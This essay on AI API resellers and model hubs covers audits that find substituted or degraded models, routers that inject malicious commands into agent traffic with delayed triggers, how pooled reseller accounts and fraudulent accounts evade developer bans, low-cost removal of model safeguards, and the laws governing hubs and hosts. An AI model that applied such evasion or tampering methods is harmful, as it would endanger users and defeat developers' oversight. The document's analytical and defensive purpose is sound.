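Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from each of three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They used LLMmap, a program that asks a model a set of questions and finds which of 60 known models gives the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers differed from that model's known answers substantially more than the official API's did.

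| Model sold | Closest match | Service | Cost of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E | Much lower |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H | Probably lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Earlier DeepSeek V3 | A | Similar |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H | Same per token, but fewer tokens |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E | Higher |
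| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | Higher |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Higher |

Chance can't explain so many failures. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% false-flag rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would be expected to fail.

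However, some of the matches are doubtful. Four of the 11 were to a more expensive model, which a reseller has no obvious reason to supply. The endpoints matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard maths test, when a model with nine billion weights should have done far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large, solved 3.33% of the same problems. LLMmap can name only models in its database, so it would match an unlisted model to whichever listed one answered most similarly.

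The evidence is more convincing when the fingerprint and the test scores agree. At service A, the fingerprint of the endpoint sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek's chat model, which is cheaper to run, and the endpoint's maths score was 38.89 points below the official one.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended. They also don't extend the results for these three services to the other 14. The sampling test that Gao and colleagues designed broadly supported the fingerprint results. It found a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons, though different settings could also cause a difference.

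### The right model with the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but it also gave the most alarming result in the audit. On a medical licensing test, it answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google.

The researchers suggest the resellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The three services' scores were so similar that they probably had a common cause, such as the same supplier or the same mishandled setting. Whatever the cause, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

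Safety researchers can be misled too. The team sent the models harmful requests disguised in various ways and gave more harmful replies higher scores. Under one attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a paper that relied on any of these resellers would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

Price did not predict quality in this sample, but three services are too few to rule out a connection. Service H usually charged more than the official price and was the only one of the 17 services with a verified Chinese website registration, but four of its eight endpoints failed the fingerprint test. Service E charged less for most models and had only two failures. But the researchers deliberately chose E's endpoints that were labelled as official, so its other offerings may be worse.

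### Reading and altering the traffic

Encryption doesn't keep a reseller from reading a customer's messages. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the reseller's router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router therefore holds everything as readable text, including any passwords or source code.

A router can also change the model's reply. This is most dangerous with an AI agent, because the reply may include a command for the agent to run on the customer's computer. If the router replaces the command, the agent can't tell that the model didn't write it.

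In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine, including one paid router, inserted malicious code into the traffic. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one attack began only after 50 normal requests, so a short test would have missed it. The researchers also planted cloud credentials as bait, and 17 routers touched them.

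About 2% of the routers altered traffic. The sample came from online marketplaces, small web shops and public communities, so the figure is weak evidence about large, documented routers. But a request can pass through several routers, and the customer usually knows only the first, so someone who picks an honest router may still be exposed to a dishonest one further along. Fu and colleagues found that checks on the customer's computer, such as blocking risky commands, help only partly.

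Customers can't assume a reseller's bill is accurate either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared these resellers, also called relays, with an official API. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At one of them, the account balance showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. A relay might really have sent those tokens, for example by adding long instructions to each request. Customers would then be paying for text they didn't write, which might also change the model's answers.

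### Why bans miss the real customer

A developer that sells directly can connect a series of suspicious requests to one account and close it. A reseller breaks that connection. Routers often hold a pool of accounts with the developer and choose one for each request. Suppose a reseller spreads the requests of 1,000 customers evenly over 100 accounts, and one customer is planning a cyberattack. Each account then carries about 1% of that customer's requests, mixed with those of up to 999 other people.

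The developer can still run a classifier on each request. The classifier may catch a blatant attack, but it will have trouble recognizing one divided into harmless-looking steps. If the developer closes an account, the reseller can move the attacker to another, while innocent customers on the closed account may lose their service.

Anthropic's prospectus attributes about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found had broken its usage policy or commercial terms. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of bans on Claude accounts, estimates that revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. These figures include other kinds of violation, so they don't measure resale alone, but they show that a developer can earn a lot from customers before discovering their violations.

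In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Chinese companies have also reportedly accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stepped up its efforts to detect such access.

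Even a developer's own service may secretly resell another model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. If that is true of Moonshot, its own service isn't always a reliable standard for testing other providers of its Kimi models.

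Criminals also benefit from resold access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It explained that attackers combine widely available hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that, of these programs, ARTEX was getting the most attention. JFrog found this hacking agent running on a resold OpenAI model.

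### What a reseller could verify

A reseller is often the only company that deals with the real customer. It could check the customer's identity, keep a record of who sent each request, and give the developer a fixed ID for each customer without revealing names. The developer could then block one customer instead of the whole reseller. A reseller can also read the requests, so it could look for misuse. But a shadow API that exists to get around a developer's restrictions has little reason to do any of this, since accurate records would help the developer find the API's customers.

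How much a reseller knows about the model depends on its supplier. If it uses its own OpenAI account to send requests straight to OpenAI's API, it knows as much as any other direct customer. If it buys from another reseller, it has only the model name that reseller gives it. It could still test each supplier with LLMmap or Gao and colleagues' method, repeat the tests at random times, and compare suppliers that claim to offer the same model. For open-weight models, it could use the stronger tests that compare answers with those from a trusted copy.

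Routers such as OpenRouter disclose their routing, so customers can run these tests on a named supplier, but disclosure doesn't show that the router has tested its suppliers. Some resellers now display badges that read "model verification passed", and Zhang and colleagues also found new websites that test resellers for substituted models. A badge is weak evidence unless it shows which test the reseller ran, when, and on which supplier.

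### What a buyer can ask for

The safest choice is to buy from the developer or a documented distributor. Zhang and colleagues recommend this wherever it is available. For everyone else, they propose four checks before using an endpoint:

1. Send at least 24 LLMmap questions and compare the results with the official model's.
2. Run Gao and colleagues' test.
3. Run a private benchmark in at least three sessions and look for unstable scores or response times.
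4. Confirm the operator's legal identity and registration.

The researchers advise avoiding any endpoint that fails even one check. In their controlled trial, the test from step 2 wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases. If its errors are independent of LLMmap's, the first two checks together would reject about 7.5% of honest endpoints (1 − 0.97 × 0.953). That error rate is reasonable for a buyer who can go elsewhere, but it is too high for a failed check to justify a public accusation. Since a reseller can change suppliers at any time, the researchers also recommend repeating some of the questions every day or every few thousand requests.

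A buyer can also ask to use their own account with the developer and have the router only forward requests. The developer then knows who the customer is, and the buyer can compare the developer's usage records with the router's. This would expose inflated token counts and requests that never reached the developer. The router could still read and alter the traffic, and this arrangement doesn't help people whom the developer refuses to serve.

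Xie and colleagues designed a router that prevents its operator from reading or altering customers' messages. Its message-handling code runs on a protected processor, and the customer's software checks the processor's attestation before sending anything. The approved program contains a fixed list of destinations, so the operator can't divert a request to an unlisted supplier. The protection added about six milliseconds per request. If the list contains only the developer's own address, the customer has good evidence that the request reached the developer, provided the processor is secure. But the operator can't monitor requests for misuse, and the developer may still see only the operator's account.

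Developers could solve the tampering problem more directly by signing every answer together with the request and the model's name. A buyer could then detect a changed command or a substituted model, no matter how many resellers handled the answer. According to Liu and colleagues, no provider enforces this kind of cryptographic check. Developers may also hesitate because signatures would let unauthorized resellers prove they were selling the real model.

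## What does the law require intermediaries to check?

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a hub to test every model before listing it. Legislators have mostly put testing duties on developers. The rules that cover hubs and hosts usually apply once a firm knows about a particular illegal item. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

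| Rule | Status | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Is the check possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Developers and a few firms that modify models | Releasing the model | Yes, for the developer |
| EU AI Act, sexual-imagery bans | Law since December 2, 2026 | Firms that market or use banned systems | Marketing or using one | Often from the name, otherwise by testing |
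| EU Digital Services Act | Law | Hubs and cloud hosts | Knowledge, usually from a notice | Yes, if the illegality is obvious |
| California AB 853, hosting clause | Law, from January 1, 2027 | Sites offering code or weights to Californians | Knowingly offering a system that doesn't mark its output | Sometimes, for complete programs |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law | Sites that publish users' content | A valid request from the person shown | Yes, for images |
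| UK Online Safety Act | Law | Sites where users share content | Running such a site | Partly |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law, parts not yet in force | Anyone with a child-abuse image generator | Making, possessing or supplying one | Only authorised testers may run the decisive test |
| China's labelling measures | Law | App stores | An app's request for listing | Yes, from paperwork |
| US cloud identity rule | Draft from 2024 | Cloud hosts and their foreign resellers | Opening a foreign customer's account | Yes, for identity |
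| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Two bills and a discussion draft | Frontier developers | Mostly the release of a model | Partly |
| NIST misuse guidelines | Voluntary draft | Developers, hubs and hosts | None | Yes |
| House chairmen's report | Advice | Mainly firms using Chinese models | None | Partly |

### Developers, distributors and modifiers in the EU

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, the roles listed in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act defines a "provider" as a firm that develops a model and markets it under its own name, so the term fits Meta or Alibaba better than an inference provider running their models.

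Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and report serious incidents.

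A hub doesn't take on these duties by storing the files. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the developer as the provider even if the model is stored in someone else's repository. A hub that supplied complete AI systems commercially might count as a distributor, but a distributor's checks apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The distributor must confirm that the system carries a CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. Any hub could make these checks, but they would show only that the developer had completed the paperwork. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

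Someone who retrains a general-purpose model can become its provider too. The Commission's guidelines draw the line at a third of the computing that went into the original, or a third of 10²⁵ operations if the modifier of a systemic-risk model doesn't know the original figure. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200, which buys 400 chip-hours at $3 each. With the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for a cloud host, that comes to

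400 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 5,000 times the compute needed to strip out a model's safeguards for $1,200, so a person who does this doesn't become the model's provider. The rule is based on compute, which is a poor guide to danger here.

The Omnibus also added two bans to the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes them as bans on nudification apps and on systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. They took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

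The Act's bans apply to marketing a system, putting it into service or using it. That describes the uploader of a nudification tool better than the hub. A hub running the tool in a Space is more exposed than one storing a LoRA file, because the Space is a working system. It is harder to say whether the ban covers general image editors. Seven of the nine that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested undressed a person on request, so a broad reading would cover most of the popular ones. If the ban covered only tools advertised for that purpose, uploaders could avoid it by wording their descriptions carefully.

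### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers any service that stores information for its users, which includes hubs and most cloud hosting. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it has to remove the content or block access quickly to keep that protection. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor stored content. A host doesn't lose its protection by searching voluntarily and in good faith.

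Hosts must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A host is treated as knowing about the content if the notice is precise enough for a careful host to see that it is illegal without detailed legal analysis. Düzgün's report on the five malicious models, which included file hashes, would easily meet that standard. A complaint that a model was secretly derived from Llama in breach of its licence probably wouldn't, because the hub would have to test the weights and interpret the licence.

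The host must also tell the uploader why it removed a model. If it leaves a similar model up, as Hugging Face did with the second Audnai model, nothing requires it to tell the public why.

Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of up to €10 million are exempt from many of the further duties, such as running an internal appeals system. The heaviest duties, including yearly risk assessments and audits, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face appears to be well below that threshold, with 18 million users worldwide, although the Act also counts visitors without accounts.

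A notice is useful only if some other law makes the model illegal. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model marketplaces fell "through the cracks" of both platform law and AI law. The new AI Act bans give people something to cite in a notice, which closes part of that gap. An abliterated language model that answers questions about hacking is still lawful in most circumstances, so a hub that received a notice about one would usually decide under its own policy.

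### California's clause for hosting platforms

California's AB 853 regulates hubs directly. It covers any website or app that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download by a California resident, even for free, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. That includes Hugging Face and, apparently, a university server that hosts one image model.

From January 1, 2027, such a platform "shall not knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place certain disclosures in its output, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The disclosures come from the state's AI Transparency Act, which AB 853 delayed to August 2, 2026. The system must let users add a visible label to images, video and audio, and must also insert a hidden mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. Systems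 that produce only text are unaffected.

The Transparency Act applies to developers whose systems have more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, as CalMatters notes. The hosting clause doesn't repeat that limit. If courts apply the same limit to hosting, the clause will affect a few famous models, which a hub will struggle to identify because it can't count the people who run a model at home. Otherwise, the clause could cover every image generator on the hub that leaves its pictures unmarked.

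Checking is also awkward because the mark is usually added by the program that runs the model, after the picture is made, rather than by the weights. A hub can run a complete program and examine a sample of its output, but it may need the developer's own detection tool to find a hidden mark. If the repository holds only weights, whether the pictures get marked depends on software the hub doesn't have. Anyone who downloads a program that passes the check can easily disable the marking, sometimes by deleting a line of code.

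According to an analysis by the California Legislature, violators of the hosting clause face the Transparency Act's existing liability. That Act sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, so one unmarked model left up for 30 days could lead to a penalty of $150,000. But a platform is liable only if it acts "knowingly", and a hub that never looks at sample pictures is less likely to meet that condition than one that does.

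### Intimate and child-abuse imagery

US federal law covers illegal images more clearly than the models that make them. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025). The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person, including realistic AI fakes, without that person's consent. Since May 2026, sites built around user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

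Under the 48-hour removal duty, a hub with a gallery would have to take down a fake nude from a model's page. The duty doesn't obviously apply to the LoRA that made the picture, because the LoRA isn't itself an image. If the LoRA stays up, the next visitor could use it to make another fake nude. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but it expressly doesn't require them to search for it.

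British law goes further on both points. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it, before anyone complains. Its definition of content includes "data of any description", which could cover model weights. The duty is to have reasonable systems, so a hub can meet it without finding every illegal file.

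The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed for generating child sexual abuse images. It received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives June 29 as the date it takes effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 what changes await further enactment* lists measures on intimate-image abuse among the parts that need further steps.

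The offence targets tools made or adapted for this purpose, so it does not cover a general image model that someone could misuse. A hub is most obviously at risk if someone reports such a tool and the hub leaves it up. Without a report, such a tool is harder to find, partly because of the law itself.

### When the test is a crime

The direct way to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the model complies, the tester has made an illegal image. The hub cannot legally keep that image or show it to others as evidence, as it could with the results of successful tests for other harms.

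CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reports that developers in Britain couldn't test whether AI systems could generate child sexual abuse material because they feared criminal liability. The amount of such material generated with AI meanwhile doubled in a year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity licensed to search for it. US federal statutes on child-abuse images also contain no exception for AI testing.

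In November 2025, the British government proposed a "technology testing defence" that would let "authorised testers" from the technology industry and child-protection charities test models without committing listed offences. The minister can amend the list of offences as the law changes. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extends the defence to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records that Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence too.

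The defence is now in the Act as a power for the minister to permit testing, including possession of the illegal generators. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of preventing future crime by testing what models can do. This doesn't protect a hub without permission. British permission also wouldn't protect an American company's staff working in the United States.

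Everyone else has to use indirect evidence. A hub can read filenames and descriptions, compare any published training images with hashes of known illegal ones, or ask an authorised charity to run the test. It can also lawfully check whether an image model makes adult pornography. A model that never does is less worrying, although this doesn't prove that it can't make illegal images. Authorising a few specialist testers and letting hubs send them suspect models would probably work better than authorising each hub, because fewer people would handle the images.

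### Identifying cloud customers

US policy on cloud hosts has focused on identifying customers. Presidential orders in 2021 and 2023 required the Commerce Department to write customer identification rules, and it proposed one in January 2024. Under the proposal, cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

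President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, when the rule was still a draft. The identity checks rested on the 2021 order, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis. A host could carry out these checks with ordinary business records. The reporting duty would have been harder to meet, since billing data doesn't show what a finished model can do.

Export law already applies to some of these customers, and its requirements depend on what the cloud company knows. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or another restricted country is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A customer who passes an identity check can still lie about the model's purpose.

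### Advice and bills in Washington

The fullest official American advice for hubs is still a draft. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST, is a set of voluntary guidelines written mainly for developers. It suggests that hubs adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and set up systems to monitor and report evidence of it. It also suggests that cloud companies protect the weights they hold from theft.

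A hub can do all of this, but none of it requires running a model. The draft also covers only models with at least tens of billions of weights. That leaves out GPT-4chan, which had about six billion, and all five malicious models that Düzgün found. The institute acknowledges that smaller, specialised models can do harm too. It also warns that safeguards are "often brittle" and that a model's test results may not predict how it behaves in real use.

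*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress for binding rules. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

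The duties in this comparison fall on developers, but an approval system would also give hubs something easy to check. If the regulator published the hashes of approved models, a hub could confirm in seconds that an upload matched one. Altered copies wouldn't match, so the regulator would have to decide which of them need separate approval.

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models and their use by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The foreword's complaint is that anyone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The report's 12 recommendations include a sourcing standard, an AI bill of materials and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work,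 according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*.

The complaint is accurate, and tests on the weights could expose many renamed copies, though not distilled models. Somebody would also have to decide whether an American company's heavily retrained version of Qwen still counts as Chinese, and a bill of materials would record the company's own answer.

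The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure that would require US companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Companies that buy through resellers may not know which models they are using.

### China's rules

China's main AI rules apply to services offered to the public. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI make providers responsible for what their services produce, and exempt research that isn't offered to the public. They apply more directly to a Chinese inference provider than to a hub that stores files.

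Labelling has driven much of the enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Since September 2025, Chinese app stores have had to ask whether an app generates content with AI, and then check its labelling documents, before listing it. This check covers only paperwork, and it is unclear whether a site that offers weights for download counts as an app store.

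For other harms, China's Civil Code requires an online service to act after a valid notice of infringement. The service can share liability if it knew or should have known about the infringement. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports a Supreme People's Court opinion that takes a similar approach to software-based generative AI, making a provider liable for harm only if it was at fault. The court's commentary adds that developers and providers have a higher duty of care when an AI system is more autonomous. Under a "should have known" standard, a hub can't avoid liability just by not checking its models, and it can't be sure in advance how much checking is enough.

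### Knowledge or checks in advance?

The best argument for holding a hub liable only once it knows about a problem is that the hub can't verify most of what a checking duty would cover. Nobody can rule out a backdoor or confirm from the files who appears in the training data. A hub liable for every bad model it failed to catch would have to refuse anything doubtful, including the many harmless files that scanners flag. Nvidia could afford lawyers and reviewers to sort these out, but a volunteer-run hub would probably close.

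Some researchers publish models that contain a backdoor to study backdoors, or models with refusals removed to study refusals. A hub that feared liability would also find it safest to delete these models, and the researchers would have trouble getting a human to reconsider the deletion.

One argument for checking models in advance is that a notice arrives after the harm has begun, and a hub can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Another is that liability based on knowledge gives a firm a reason to stay ignorant. The EU protects hosts that search in good faith, but they must still act quickly to remove any illegal content they find. California's clause has a similar effect, since a hub that tests image generators learns which ones break the rule.

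Whether a small hub could afford advance checks depends on which ones the law requires. It could afford the ten-minute behaviour test but not expert evaluations. If a law simply required hubs to "ensure safety", the hub would not know which of the two it had to do.

Legislators would do better to require a short list of specific automatic checks. The law could require hubs to reject GGUF files with extra data after the weights, block files whose hashes match known malware, and label unscanned files as unscanned. These checks take little computation, raise few false alarms, and don't require anyone to judge what a model is for. A hub that had done them would be liable for other problems only after it knew about them. The rule could be stricter for image-editing Spaces, because the hub runs them and can switch them off.

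Such a law would also need to protect hubs that check more than it requires. A hub that runs an extra test and misses something shouldn't be worse off than one that never ran the test. Research models could stay up if they had a clear label and a named contact, so that when a scanner flagged one, the hub would email the contact before deleting anything.

The EU takes another approach to defective products. Under rules that member states must apply from December 9, 2026, an injured person can claim against a distributor that fails to name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. The rules exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, so they will seldom cover a hub's free downloads. But legislators could apply the same idea to resellers, who often know which company supplied a model and have reasons not to disclose it. A reseller could then avoid liability by naming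 its supplier, without testing the model.
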